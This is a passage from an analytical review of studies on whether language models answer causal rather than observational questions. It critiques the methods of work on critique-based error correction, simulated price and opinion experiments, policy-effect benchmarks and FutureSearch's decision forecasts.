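Chang and Geng next tried to correct the errors. They report large gains for two models from causal critique, a short text that explains what is wrong with the reasoning. GPT-4 Turbo corrected 31% of its wrong answers after "Are you sure this is correct?" and 91% after causal critique. For GPT-5.2, the figures were 25% and 78%.

These comparisons greatly overstate what the causal content contributes. The critique prompt used the benchmark's own explanation of the flaw. It also told the model that it had evaluated the claim incorrectly, which revealed the correct answer because there were only two options.

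Retesting only wrong answers adds to the problem, because anything that makes a model change its answer then looks like an improvement. A model that switched its answer every time would correct all of them, and one that answered by coin toss would correct half. To find out whether a prompt is useful, researchers must also test it on questions the model had answered correctly.

Chang and Geng did this in a follow-up experiment, which also separated the parts of the critique prompt. In some conditions, GPT-4o wrote the critique from the scenario and the model's reasoning, without access to the correct answer. The table shows the results for GPT-4 Turbo. Its last column applies the measured rates to all 170 wrong and 1,190 right answers, starting from an accuracy of 87.5%.

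| What GPT-4 Turbo received | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers lost (49 tested) | Implied accuracy on all 1,360 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Are you sure?" | 54% | 6% | 89% |
| Told it was wrong, with no critique | 82% | 31% | 71% |
| Told it was wrong, with the benchmark's critique | 89% | 6% | 93% |
| Told it was wrong, with GPT-4o's causal critique | 85% | 10% | 89% |
| GPT-4o's causal critique alone | 56% | 0% | 94% |
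| GPT-4o's non-causal critique alone | 35% | 0% | 92% |

Simply telling GPT-4 Turbo that it was wrong corrected 82% of its errors, and GPT-4o's causal critique raised this by only three points. But telling it that every answer was wrong would reduce its accuracy from 87.5% to 71%, because it would also change nearly a third of its right answers. The causal critique made it much better at choosing which answers to keep.

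On its own, the causal critique corrected about as many errors as "Are you sure?" did, although two other runs gave somewhat higher figures of 59% and 64%. It clearly corrected more errors than a non-causal critique of similar length, so the causal content helped GPT-4 Turbo. The causal content made no real difference to GPT-5.2, which corrected 93% of its errors with the causal critique and 92% with the non-causal one, but this result deserves little weight because it comes from the run with the 99% collapse rate.

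The zero in the table is less reassuring than it looks, because the right answer here is always "no" and a critique that points out missing controls pushes the model towards "no". A model that has already said "no" therefore has little reason to change its answer. The same critique might well lead a model to reject a valid claim, such as the result of a randomised trial, but the experiment didn't test this because it included no valid claims.

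The baseline also varies widely between experiments. Asking GPT-4 Turbo "Are you sure?" corrected 31% of its errors in the main experiment, 54% in the follow-up and 5% on a larger set of cases. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the figures were 90% in one experiment and 32% in another. Chang and Geng divide models into "compliant" ones, which respond to a simple challenge, and "stubborn" ones, which need causal critique, but the same model could fall into either group depending on the experiment.

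### When critique makes answers worse

Critique can do more harm than good when a model is already right most of the time. Chang and Geng tracked answers before and after critique in 5,996 trials:

| | Right after critique | Wrong after critique |
|---|---|---|
| Right before | 92.5% | 2.0% |
| Wrong before | 1.6% | 3.9% |

Critique made about 120 right answers wrong and corrected about 96 wrong ones, a net loss. It corrected 29% of the answers that were wrong at first and changed only about 2% of the right ones to wrong, but far more answers were right to begin with.

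The tone of the critique affected the balance for some models. When the reviewer was authoritative instead of polite, GPT-3.5 ended up with 16 fewer correct answers per 1,000 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with seven fewer. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained six, and GPT-4o didn't change. Chang and Geng suggest sending a question to another model or to a person when critique does net harm. That requires a way to recognise a probable error without the answer key.

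The critique experiments show that a specific objection can help some models correct a causal judgment. A causal instruction alone contains no such objection, so the model has to identify the confounder itself, as it had to when Okumura asked it to reconsider.

### Seeing an effect where there is no association

Models can also get causal questions wrong without confusing correlation and causation. In *Do Large Language Models Show Biases in Causal Learning?*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) adapted a standard psychology experiment, the contingency judgment task. They gave models lists of 20 to 100 patients that showed whether each patient took a treatment and whether each recovered. In each of the 1,000 lists, treated and untreated patients recovered at the same rate.

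The models had to rate the treatment's effectiveness from 0 to 100. The correct rating was 0, but GPT-4o-Mini gave an average of 76, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 41 and Gemini 1.5 Pro 33. GPT-4o-Mini never answered 0, Claude did so 4.6% of the time and Gemini 20.5%. Ratings were no lower for invented treatments such as "Glimber", so the models' training on real medicines doesn't fully explain the high ratings.

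The observational and interventional answers are the same here, so this isn't rung collapse. A model that mistook correlation for causation would have found no correlation and correctly answered 0. A warning about confounders would also be irrelevant. The models needed to compare the two groups' recovery rates, and apparently they didn't.

The format of the task probably made the results worse. The prompt required a number with no explanation, so the models couldn't count the patients in writing before they answered. It also labelled 50 as "quite effective", which turns a noncommittal midpoint answer into a strong claim. Claude and Gemini both had a median of 50. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that models may avoid extreme ratings, and 0 is an endpoint of the scale.

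A rating slightly above 0 could be defensible for the shortest lists. If 20 patients were split evenly between treatment and no treatment and 40% of each group recovered, the 95% interval for the difference in recovery rates would run from about minus 43 to plus 43 percentage points. Data this imprecise would give a doctor who already believed that paracetamol reduces fever no reason to abandon that belief. But this can't justify an average rating of 76 when some of the treatments were invented.

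Carro and colleagues take their findings as support for the view that models reproduce causal language without understanding it. That conclusion is too strong for a test of three models from 2024 that had no room to write out their reasoning. A simpler possibility is that the models based their ratings mainly on the treated patients. A model that reported the share of treated patients who recovered, P(Y|X), would answer 40 in the example above, and 80 if four in five patients recovered with or without the treatment. Comparing each rating with the recovery rate among the treated patients in its list would test this.

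## Simulated experiments compared with real ones

In a simulated experiment, a language model plays the part of many people while a researcher varies one thing they see, such as a price or a headline. The model's answers give an estimate of the effect, which can be compared with the true effect from a randomised experiment on real people. Simulated experiments therefore test most directly whether a causal instruction changes the quantity a model estimates, whereas the studies of advice mostly measured warnings and verdicts.

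Simulations reproduce many real effects even without special wording. Gui and Toubia cite a 2024 study by Hewitt and colleagues, in which GPT-4's predictions for 70 US experiments correlated strongly with the actual effects (0.85) but overstated their size. In another study they cite, simulations reproduced only about half of the effects from 11 behavioural economics experiments. Neither result shows whether models do better when told that the treatment was randomly assigned, which Gui and Toubia tested with grocery prices.

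### The price of groceries

One study tested a top-selling product from each of 40 categories, including Coca-Cola, butter and AA batteries, at 11 prices from zero to twice the regular price. GPT-4o-mini played a grocery store customer and decided 50 times at each price whether to buy the product. To measure the real effect of price, the study also surveyed about 1,000 Americans, who decided whether to buy each product at a randomly drawn price.

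The survey respondents bought less as the price rose. The simulated customers' demand followed an inverted U, so over part of the range a higher price made them more likely to buy. The curve kept this shape when the researchers left out the price of zero, which might have distorted the model's answers.

Further prompts suggested that this happened because the model read the price observationally, as Gui and Toubia expected. They stated the current price and asked the model to fill in something else, such as what the customer had paid last time. The model's guesses about the last price, a rival brand's price and the days left before the product expired all rose with the current price. These may well rise together in real shops, but a researcher who doubles today's price can't change what the customer paid last month.

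This is a plausible explanation for the odd demand curve, but the experiment doesn't prove it. The model's guesses and purchase decisions came from separate prompts, so they may not have relied on the same assumptions. The model could also have treated a very low price as a sign of poor quality.

### Telling the model about the experiment

Gui and Toubia's remedy is to unblind the model by telling it that the price is random and what range it comes from. Researchers usually hide such details from human participants, who might otherwise change their behaviour to suit the experiment.

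The ordinary prompt cast the model as a customer. The unblinded prompt cast it as an expert in predicting customer behaviour and gave the lowest and highest possible prices. It also stated that the price was drawn uniformly at random, and that the customer saw only one price and didn't know it was random.

For GPT-4o-mini, the mean absolute error (the average gap between simulated and real purchase rates) fell from 0.532 to 0.397. It also fell by between 1% and over 60% for every other GPT model in the comparison, which ranged from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4.1 and included reasoning models.

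GPT-4o-mini's error of 0.532 is worse than always answering 50%, regardless of product or price, because that answer can never be off by more than 0.5. Its unblinded error of 0.397 would beat this constant guess only if real purchase rates were typically below about 10% or above about 90%.

The error is also a poor measure of the effect of price, because it compares purchase rates one price at a time. Suppose 70% of people buy at a low price and 30% at a high one. A model that predicts 10% for both is off by 60 and 20 points, or 40 on average. If a new prompt moves both predictions to 50%, the average error halves to 20 points, but the simulated effect of price is still zero. The error in the change in purchase rate from one price to another would be a better measure.

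### What else the new prompt changed

Even if the effect of price did become more accurate, the word "randomly" might not be the reason, because the new prompt also changed the model's role and gave it useful information about the price. The price range ran from zero to twice the regular price, so the regular price was its midpoint. Given a range of $0 to $10.56 for butter, a model could infer that $5.28 is an ordinary price without relying on prior information about what butter costs.

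*What Makes a Sale?* (2026) reports 9,600 simulated purchases with eight language models. Removing the original price and the discount label from the prompts, leaving only the final price, reduced the buyers' price elasticity (how strongly purchases respond to price) to about 54% of its earlier value. Nearly half of the response therefore depended on these cues, although removing them changed nothing in the prompts about whether the price was random.

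The change of role could matter too, because a customer decides for one person while an expert predicts what people in general will do. *Bias Cascade* (2026) treats these as separate abilities and tests eight models both on judging what an effect should be and on producing it through simulated people. A model could correctly predict that higher prices reduce demand but still play a customer who buys at any price.

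A cleaner test would keep the expert role and the price range in every prompt and change only the sentence about how the price is set. In one version a researcher would draw it at random, and in the other the shop would set it as usual. The answers should differ only if the model takes this difference into account. Gui and Toubia didn't separate the changes like this, so their result supports the unblinded prompt as a whole but not the causal wording alone.

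*Experimental and Observational Inferences from LLMs*, a paper from Brigham Young University, addresses the same problem in political science. It examines how researchers can get causal estimates from a model "instead of parallel observational estimates", and tests a research design by replicating one published article. A single replication can demonstrate the method, but it can't show how often models confuse the two kinds of estimate.

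### Fine-tuning on real purchases

Gui and Toubia also fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on the survey answers. They divided the products into four groups, such as drinks and snacks, trained on three groups and tested on the fourth. They trained some versions on ordinary prompts and others on unblinded ones, then tested each version with both kinds.

They then repeated the exercise with 10,000 Amazon purchases added to the training data. These records are observational and include only things that people bought. The table shows the mean absolute error in each case.

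| Training data and prompts | Tested with ordinary prompt | Tested with unblinded prompt |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 0.532 | 0.397 |
| Survey, ordinary | 0.134 | 0.128 |
| Survey, unblinded | 0.130 | 0.113 |
| Survey and Amazon, ordinary | 0.233 | 0.126 |
| Survey and Amazon, unblinded | 0.145 | 0.120 |

Training on the survey helped far more than unblinding did. After a model was trained on the survey with ordinary prompts, unblinding the test prompt reduced its error only from 0.134 to 0.128. This fits Gui and Toubia's argument about ambiguity, because every ordinary prompt in that training set was paired with an answer about a random price, so the model saw the prompt used with only one meaning.

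The Amazon data brought the ambiguity back. The fourth row of the table is the study's best evidence that wording can change an answer. Only the test prompt differed between the two columns, and the error fell from 0.233 to 0.126. The new wording almost completely undid the damage from the Amazon data, even though the model had not been trained on any unblinded prompts.

It probably did so by helping the model tell the two datasets apart, which doesn't require understanding causes. In the Amazon examples, the model was also given the role of a customer and the answer was always "purchase", which presumably taught it to buy too readily in that role. The unblinded prompt gave it a different role and mentioned a survey. Either cue could have led it back to the survey answers, even without the statement that the price was random.

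A more demanding version would replace the Amazon records with data from shops whose prices rise and fall with demand, and would include people who decided not to buy. Both the shop data and the survey would then contain a relationship between price and purchases, but only the survey would show the effect of price on purchases. If describing the random draw made the model switch from the relationship in the shop data to the one in the survey, that would be good evidence that the description works as a causal instruction.

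### Describing the customer instead

An alternative to unblinding is to specify the missing details, so that the model has less to infer from the price. Gui and Toubia gave each simulated customer an age, income, occupation and other demographic traits. The demand curve improved on average but didn't match the real one.

The researchers also added a rival's price to the prompt. They set the price of a competing soft drink at $8.26, the regular price of a 12-pack of Coca-Cola, and varied the price of the Coca-Cola. The simulated customers always bought the Coca-Cola when it cost $8.26 or less and never when it cost more. Real shoppers often don't check the rival's price, and many would pay a little extra for a brand they like. Stating a fact in the prompt stops the model from guessing it, but can also make the simulated customer give it too much weight, an effect psychologists call focalism.

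The same trade-off appeared when Gui and Toubia simulated a different panel of people, about whom they had much more information. With 14 demographic traits in the prompt, the error was 0.225. Adding a score for how easily each person spends money reduced it to 0.097. As they added more measures, such as risk aversion, financial literacy and attitudes to the environment, the error rose back to about 0.2.

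Adding one relevant fact about the customer more than halved the error, without any mention of an experiment. This gain isn't directly comparable with the gain from unblinding because the panel is different, but it shows that a large improvement in a simulation can come from something other than the model recognising a causal question. A person's spending habits would affect how often they buy at every price, so including them could reduce the average error without correcting the estimated effect of price.

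### Simulated people who change with the treatment

The problem extends beyond prices. *The Illusion of Intervention* (Lin, Yun and colleagues, 2026) argues that the treatment in a simulated experiment can change who the simulated person is. Its example is a 30-year-old man who talks to one of two health coaches. If the coach discusses exercise in technical terms, the model may simulate a serious athlete, because athletes are the people who usually have such conversations. If the coach talks more generally, it may simulate someone less active.

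A real experiment compares the same kinds of people under both treatments. Let X be the coach, Y the man's satisfaction and Z the traits that the prompt leaves out, such as whether he is an athlete. For a given description of the man, the experiment and the simulation then average over Z with different weights:

P(Y|do(X)) = Σ P(Y|X, Z) × P(Z)

P(Y|X) = Σ P(Y|X, Z) × P(Z|X)

These are the two formulas from the crisis example, with the man's traits in place of the crisis. To see how much the weights can matter, suppose half of all 30-year-old men are athletes, but the model simulates an athlete 80% of the time with the technical coach and 20% with the general one.

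| | Athletes satisfied | Others satisfied | All satisfied, real experiment | All satisfied, simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical coach | 80% | 40% | 60% | 72% |
| General coach | 70% | 60% | 65% | 62% |

The general coach is better by 5 points in the real experiment, but the technical coach looks better by 10 points in the simulation. Lin and colleagues write the true effect as the simulated effect minus the bias from drift, which here is −5 = 10 − 15. Drift can also make a real effect look too small, so there is no general rule for correcting it.

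### Negative control outcomes

Nobody can observe a simulated person's hidden traits directly, so Lin and colleagues look for drift with negative control outcomes, which are facts the treatment can't affect, such as the person's race. If the model's answers about race change with the treatment, it must be simulating different people.

The experiments covered six models from the Qwen, Gemma, GPT-OSS and Gemini families, including the large Gemma-4-31B and the small Gemma-3-4B. In a simulated opinion survey, the model received only the respondent's age and sex. It then received a statement arguing for or against making border enforcement a priority, and answered how much of a priority reducing illegal immigration should be. In separate branches of the conversation, it answered questions about the respondent's race, citizenship, party and ideology, and about other political issues.

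In the other two experiments, a second model gave a positive or negative recommendation of a book or film, and the simulated person then said how likely they were to read or watch it.

Lin and colleagues measured drift with total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of percentages. If respondents were 60% Republican and 40% Democratic after one statement, and the reverse after the other, the distance would be 0.2. They found substantial distances across the models and datasets, though GPT-OSS-20B and Gemma-3-4B showed very little drift in the film experiment.

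They suggest that more capable models drift more because they are better at inferring who would plausibly be in a given conversation. That may be true, but the evidence is mixed, since Gemma-3-4B, the smallest of the six models, had the largest distance in the survey.

Part of any measured distance is due to chance. With 30 answers per treatment to a question that splits 50–50, the expected distance is about 0.10 even without drift. With five answers, the number used for Gemini 3 Flash, it is about 0.25. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that the measure can't be expected to reach zero, but chance differences this large make moderate distances hard to interpret.

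Some of the negative controls are also doubtful. One of the statements mentions national security, and one control question is about how much of a priority dealing with terrorism should be. A real respondent might well answer that question differently after reading the statement, while remaining the same person. Race and citizenship are safer choices, but they may not reveal drift in the traits that matter, since a simulated reader could become much more interested in war novels with no change of race.

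A related check replaces the treatment instead of the outcome. *Does Your Trial Simulator Know What the Drug Does?* (2026) applies it to simulated clinical trials, swapping the real drug for one that shouldn't treat the condition, such as the allergy medicine loratadine in a trial for heart or metabolic disease. If the model still predicts the same benefit, it must be relying on other details of the trial. The paper also exchanges the treatment and control groups, which should reverse the predicted effect. Both checks could be used on simulated policies too, and neither requires knowing the true effect.

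### Why more demographics can make drift worse

Lin and colleagues tried to reduce drift by adding detail to the description of the person. After each round, they asked the simulated people about further traits, chose one answer at random from either treatment group, and added it to the description for both groups. This meant that the person's income, for example, could no longer depend on which statement they had read.

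In the survey, adding region, income, education and marital status in the early rounds increased drift for several models, including Gemma-3 and Qwen3. Drift began to fall when the researchers added religion, and fell further when they added 20 questions about the topic itself, such as whether the person works in an industry that employs many immigrants.

Lin and colleagues compare this to a known problem in ordinary statistics, where adjusting for some confounders but not others can increase the bias. Suppose a statement in favour of border enforcement leads the model to simulate someone more conservative but also poorer, and the model associates being poorer with voting Democrat. The effects of these two differences partly cancel, so the person's party changes little. If the prompt fixes the person's income, only their conservatism still varies, and the difference in party grows.

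The later improvement may be partly an artefact, because a detailed description makes the model's answers more predictable and so reduces the differences that arise between groups by chance. If a question splits 95–5 instead of 50–50, the expected distance without any drift falls from about 0.10 to 0.04. The remedy also hardly changed the distance for GPT-OSS-20B in the book and film experiments.

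The simulated effects changed during the early rounds and then stabilized. This suggests that drift had influenced the original estimates, but stable estimates can still be wrong, and Lin and colleagues had no human experiment to compare them with. Gui and Toubia's results also call for caution, because their simulated customers became less realistic when the prompt contained too many details.

Lin and colleagues didn't tell the model that the treatment was assigned at random. It would be easy to add a sentence saying that a coin toss decided which coach the man would talk to, then check whether the model still portrays him as an athlete more often with the technical coach. If the sentence made this drift disappear, it would have changed something much closer to the model's calculation than the phrasing of its answer.

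### Upworthy's headlines

Field experiments are a harder test because they record what people did rather than what they say they would do. *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing* (Persson, Schultzberg and Ankargren, 2026) used tests from the website Upworthy, which randomly showed visitors different headlines for the same article. In 417 of these tests, exactly one of the two most-viewed headlines was a question.

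The researchers gave GPT-4o-mini one headline at a time and had it predict how often a typical Facebook user of the period would click on it. They averaged ten predictions for each headline. Question headlines reduced the real click rate by 0.116 percentage points, and the model predicted a reduction of 0.045 points, or 39% of the real effect.

Persson and colleagues attribute this shortfall to random noise in the model's answers, but noise can't be the main reason. Errors that are as often too high as too low cancel out when averaged over hundreds of headlines, so they make the estimate less precise without shrinking it. The model's average predictions for headlines with and without a question must have been too similar.

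Noise does matter for the next step, calibration, in which the researchers used real click rates to learn how to correct the model's predictions. Noisy predictions get too little weight in the correction, which shrinks the effect. The best calibrated estimate was a reduction of 0.079 points, about two thirds of the human effect. Persson and colleagues say that calibration closed the gap. The remaining difference is within the margin of error, but that margin is wide.

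Confounding could also have contributed to the original shortfall. The prompt didn't specify that the article stayed the same, so the model may have predicted as if editors use questions for certain kinds of story. The predicted harm from a question would then be too small if those stories tend to be more popular, and too large if they tend to be less popular. The study can't show whether this happened because it used a single prompt. A second prompt, explaining that Upworthy had chosen at random between two headlines for one article, would have tested this explanation on real behaviour.

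### Predicting published policy effects

Most policies have no randomised experiment to simulate, but economists have estimated many effects by other means, such as comparing similar places with and without a new law. *EconCausal* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2025) collects 10,490 such findings from leading economics and finance journals. Given a short description of the setting, such as a minimum-wage increase during a regional recession, a model predicts whether the effect was positive, negative, mixed or not statistically significant.

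In the October 2026 revision, which covers 19 models, the best of them predicted about 84% of the findings correctly. The models did much worse when the study had found no significant effect, with an average accuracy of 19% across all models and tasks. A model that predicts an effect for every policy will often be right about published findings, but a minister can't safely rely on it when a policy may have no effect.

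The benchmark can't show whether causal wording helps, because models are asked for the causal effect in all the main prompts. It also doesn't record the raw correlation. In many cases the correlation and the effect presumably have the same sign, so a model could answer the observational question and still be marked correct.

Lee and colleagues varied the wording in a harder task, in which models saw the result of a related study and then predicted the result in a new setting. In 124 of the 415 pairs of studies, the two studies had reached different conclusions. On those pairs, accuracy fell from 56% without the related study to 44% with it, because the models often copied its result.

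One version of the prompt warned that effects vary between settings and told the model to treat the example only as background. A simpler version removed the expert role and the definitions. Neither changed the overall pattern, in which models did even worse when the example's result was deliberately false. The warning concerned a different error from confusing observation with intervention, but the comparison is useful because the warning described the error accurately and the models still had the same difficulty.

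### Which wording helped with policy questions

In *Thinking Fast, Thinking Wrong*, Yanjie He (2026) found much larger differences between prompts. The study tested GPT-5.2, GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 on 40 well-known policy evaluations. For 26 of the policies, the model had to say whether an outcome would have increased, decreased or not changed significantly if the policy had not been introduced. The table shows average accuracy on those 26.

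| Prompt | Correct |
|---|---|
| Plain question | 72% |
| Role of an econometrician, with a request to consider "the causal mechanisms involved" | 53% |
| Think step by step about causal channels and confounders | 93% |
| Fill in a template with causal mechanisms, confounders and a prediction | 94% |
| Statement that some analysts see no effect | 34% |

The econometrician prompt is the closest to a general causal instruction, and it made the answers worse. The prompts that made the model list the channels and confounders greatly improved the answers. This resembles the results on Corr2Cause, where giving the model a procedure helped much more than asking it for causal analysis.

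The comparison has a serious flaw, though, because the econometrician prompt asked for a one-word answer, whereas the two successful prompts asked the models to write out an analysis first. The models may have done better simply because they could reason in writing. A prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning without mentioning causes or confounders would have tested this.

The choice of policies also penalizes caution, because "no significant change" is not the correct answer for any of the 26. Any prompt that makes a model more likely to give that answer will lower its score, and 65% of the errors with the econometrician prompt were of this kind. Some of those answers might have been correct if the set had included ineffective policies. The other 14 questions favor caution instead. They are yes-or-no questions whose correct answer is always no, so the models' 98.7% accuracy on them means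 very little.

Many of the remaining errors may have come from the word "not" in the question. If smaller classes raise test scores, the correct answer is that scores would have decreased without them. Ignoring the "not" would change an otherwise correct answer to "increase". When the right answer was "increase", 72% of the errors were "decrease", as this mistake would produce. It would also explain why the models did no better on obvious policies (68%) than on surprising ones (69%).

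Yanjie He instead attributes the errors to models failing to overcome their first intuition. Consistent with this, written reasoning helped less with surprising policies, such as daycare fines for late pickup, which made parents come later. But this doesn't explain why models made so many errors on policies whose effects match intuition. Asking what the policy did, without the negation, would distinguish the two explanations.

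Prompt wording may also matter less as models improve. GPT-5.2 averaged 94% on these questions across all five prompts, compared with 52% for GPT-4.1. With an average that high, no prompt can have lowered GPT-5.2's accuracy by much.

For these 26 policies, every prompt, including the plain one, included a question about what would have happened without the policy. None included an observational question, such as whether violent crime is higher in states that let people carry concealed handguns. The differences in the table therefore show how well each prompt helped the models answer a causal question, but not whether any model had been answering an observational one before.

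## Forecasting products that instruct the model to answer causally

At least one commercial product, FutureSearch's AI forecasting system, has separate modes for observational and interventional questions. The system researches questions on the web and returns probabilities. FutureSearch's *Forecast Conditional Scenarios* explains that a conditional forecast estimates the outcome in worlds where a condition turns out to hold, which is an observational question. A decision forecast uses a causal instruction to estimate the outcome under each option that someone could choose.

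### A pause that looked dangerous

The example behind the second mode comes from FutureSearch's *Introducing Decision Forecasts*. Its author, playing a senior US policymaker, asked Claude Opus 5, an Anthropic model, about a law pausing the training of frontier AI before the end of 2026. Opus 5 put the probability of an AI-caused event with more than $1 billion in damages at about 62% if the pause passed and 8% if it didn't.

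Opus 5's reasoning points to a confounder behind these figures, although someone who read them as advice would conclude that a pause makes disaster about eight times as likely. Opus 5 gave the pause a 1.5% chance of passing and reasoned that a government opposed to regulation would change course within weeks only after a severe shock. That shock, like the crisis that prompts an emergency policy, is a confounder because it could also lead to the damages.

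A protective pause could produce the same forecasts. In a made-up example, a shock has a 2% chance of happening, and a pause passes 70% of the time after a shock and 0.1% of the time otherwise.

| Probability of disaster | With a pause | Without a pause |
|---|---|---|
| After a shock | 66% | 75% |
| With no shock | 6% | 7.6% |
| Overall, if Congress chooses | 62% | 8% |
| Overall, if someone imposes the choice | 7.2% | 8.9% |

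Opus 5 answered the question in its prompt, so the example isn't a case of rung collapse. FutureSearch calls the answer a well-reasoned conditional forecast and attributes the problem to the question. The example would be rung collapse if Opus 5 gave similar figures for similar reasons after being told to answer causally, but FutureSearch says "We didn't fix this example" and publishes no forecast for the pause made with that instruction.

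Even the last row of the table would overstate how much one policymaker can change the risk. If a policymaker can only back the bill, and doing so raises its chance of passing by one percentage point, the risk changes by a hundredth of the gap between 8.9% and 7.2%, or 0.017 percentage points.

### The instruction and its four conditions

To get a decision forecast, the user lists the options, such as donating $0, $100 or $1,000, and FutureSearch adds a paragraph of context. In it, FutureSearch tells the model to imagine being in the room with the decision maker, who will decide soon and will be influenced by its forecast. It also tells the model to forecast the outcome under each option as a separate hypothetical, and to count all downstream consequences, including other people's reactions, rather than hold everyone else's behaviour fixed.

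The paragraph supplies no graph, list of confounders or procedure. In that respect, it is more like the general requests that helped models little on Corr2Cause than the step-by-step prompts that helped them a lot.

FutureSearch's *Decision*, the reference page for the tool, requires a decision forecast to reason through mechanism, "never through what your choice would reveal about the world." In the pause example, this would rule out inferring that there must have been a shock because a pause passed.

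Users can supply their own assumptions, which replace all the default ones. The page's sample replacement covers publicity, other funders and timing, but omits the rule about mechanism, which forbids observational reasoning. If the replacement works as described, using the sample would remove that rule unless the tool repeats it elsewhere in its prompt.

FutureSearch says that a decision forecast reflects causation only under four conditions:

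- Someone specific is deciding. With a committee, the forecaster starts to reason about what would bring its members to agree.
- The decider supplies the context.
- The decision is soon. Otherwise the forecaster has to predict how the world will change before anyone decides.
- The decision is hard to unmake. If it isn't, an option rejected this month may return the next.

The company presents these conditions as lessons from practice, but there is also a theoretical reason for the first three to help. With a single decider, shared context and a short wait, the choice reveals less that the forecaster didn't already know, so there is less confounding. The fourth condition addresses a different problem. The options in a reversible decision can soon lead to the same outcome, so the decision's effect may be small and hard to forecast.

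This makes the recommended uses a poor test of the instruction. The better the conditions hold, the closer the observational and interventional answers are, so a model that ignored the instruction would give nearly the same forecast as one that followed it. The pause would be a far better test because it fails to meet several of the conditions. For example, Congress and the president decide jointly and could later repeal the law.

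FutureSearch doesn't consistently keep to the conditions. Its guide for programmers, *Forecast a Decision*, recommends decision forecasts whenever the "if" is someone's decision, including one by "a regulator or a government", so the advice would cover the pause.

The company has also applied the method to corporate boards, where it acknowledges that the conditions only partly hold. A board can keep its chief executive today and dismiss them next month, and it has private information. FutureSearch's *Dump the CEO, Thirty Years Later* forecast earnings per share three years ahead at eight companies. At every company, the median forecast was lower if the chief executive was replaced, although the difference at Tesla was only two cents.

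A disrupted transition could explain the lower earnings forecasts, and the forecast differences were small relative to the uncertainty. But a model answering the observational question would also forecast lower earnings, because boards tend to dismiss the heads of companies in trouble. FutureSearch is somewhat reassured that it got similar differences when it ran the forecasts again, but so would a model that consistently answered the observational question.

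The same piece shows that a forecast can depend heavily on which intervention the user describes. It put Adobe's median share price at $307 if the board replaced its chief executive and $316 if it didn't. FutureSearch's earlier *Fire the CEO* had found that promoting the executive David Wadhwani would raise Adobe's price by 3.4% compared with a slow search for a successor. In the earlier forecast, a named person took over within weeks. In the later one, the board decided on the dismissal before looking for a successor. Both questions are interventional, so an instruction to answer causally doesn't determine which one the model should answer.

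### Two kinds of signal

A foundation's grant can help a project by signaling its quality to other funders, who may then give money too. A forecaster may also take the grant as evidence that the project is good, which makes success look more likely even though the grant didn't cause that quality. *Using forecasts to inform donation decisions*, a forum post by a FutureSearch employee who discloses the connection, gives this second kind of signal as the reason for developing decision forecasts.

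Suppose half of all projects are strong and half are weak. Without a grant, 60% of the strong ones and 20% of the weak ones succeed. A grant raises either success rate by 10 percentage points, and the money a public grant attracts from others raises it by another 5 points. The foundation can partly tell the projects apart, so it funds 80% of the strong ones and 20% of the weak ones.

| Projects that succeed | With a grant | Without a grant | Difference |
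|---|---|---|---|
| The foundation chooses, and announces its grants | 67% | 28% | 39 points |
| Someone imposes the choice, with a public grant | 55% | 40% | 15 points |
| Someone imposes the choice, with an anonymous grant | 50% | 40% | 10 points |

The foundation's skill at picking good projects accounts for 24 of the 39 points in the first row. A decision forecast should leave out those 24 points but keep the 5 points from follow-on funding.

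That is hard because the other funders treat the grant as evidence of quality, and the model has to predict their reactions without making the same inference. If it assumes that everyone knows the grant is arbitrary, its forecast leaves out the 5 points of real effect. If it relaxes the rule against treating the grant as evidence, its forecast again includes some of the 24 points. The model is instructed to count other funders' reactions, but only an experiment could show whether it keeps the funders' inference separate from its own.

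### Eighteen grant proposals

FutureSearch's *Forecasting the outcomes of philanthropic grants* applies the method to 18 AI safety projects that were seeking funding at the end of July 2026. For each project, the system forecast one outcome at three funding levels: nothing, a partial grant, and the full amount still needed. Each outcome required outsiders to act publicly on the project's new work by the end of 2028. For example, the outcome for the campaign group ControlAI required 250 parliamentarians to be on its public statements.

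| Project | No grant | Partial grant | Full grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | 39% | 54% | 70% |
| Transluce | 21% | 25% | 31% |
| GPAI Policy Lab | 11% | 16% | 27% |
| Tarbell Center for AI Journalism | 78% | 79% | 81% |
| Average of all 18 | 33% | – | 47% |

The gains from full funding ranged from 3 points to 31, the gain for ControlAI. The ControlAI rationale discusses what the money would buy. It starts from 120 to 130 qualifying names, calculates that the group needs about four more a month, and estimates that $250,000 would add 25 to 45 signatures. This reasoning fits the instruction to answer causally. However, a conditional forecast would also need it, and would then add whatever the grant reveals about the project. The presence of a mechanism in the rationale therefore doesn't show that the forecast excludes that information.

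The study also had no real donor. According to FutureSearch's programming guide, the published run left out the extra context where a funder would describe itself. A forecaster can't infer much about a project from an unspecified donor's choice, so the observational answer may have been close to the causal one anyway.

FutureSearch does not give forecasts for the same projects without the causal instruction, so readers cannot tell what the instruction changed. It compared its system with Claude Code, an AI agent from Anthropic, on three of the projects, but it gave Claude the same causal framing, explaining that agents otherwise tend to think about worlds in which the project is fully funded. Using the same framing makes the comparison between the two forecasters fair, but it also means that FutureSearch assumes the framing helps instead of measuring whether it does.

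The published comparison is mostly about the chance of success with no grant:

| Project | FutureSearch | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Transluce | 21% | 25% |
| ControlAI | 39% | 55% |
| GPAI Policy Lab | 11% | 28% |

FutureSearch says that Claude accepted ControlAI's own count of its supporters. For the GPAI Policy Lab, Claude found favourable evidence that FutureSearch's system had missed, including the August 2026 start of enforcement of EU rules on general-purpose AI. These are differences in research, and without Claude's figures for the funded cases, the comparison doesn't show whether the two systems' estimates of a grant's effect agreed.

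A more useful experiment would run the same system with and without the causal framing, and vary how the donor chooses projects. The framing should shrink the gap between forecasts with and without funding if the donor has a record of choosing projects that succeed, but should not change the gap if the donor chooses by lottery.

FutureSearch says it is confident in its forecasts because its system has beaten the leading off-the-shelf agents on thousands of other questions. That record is a good reason to take the no-grant forecasts seriously, but it gives much less reason to trust the predicted differences between funding levels that a donor is paying to learn.

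### What a good record can't show

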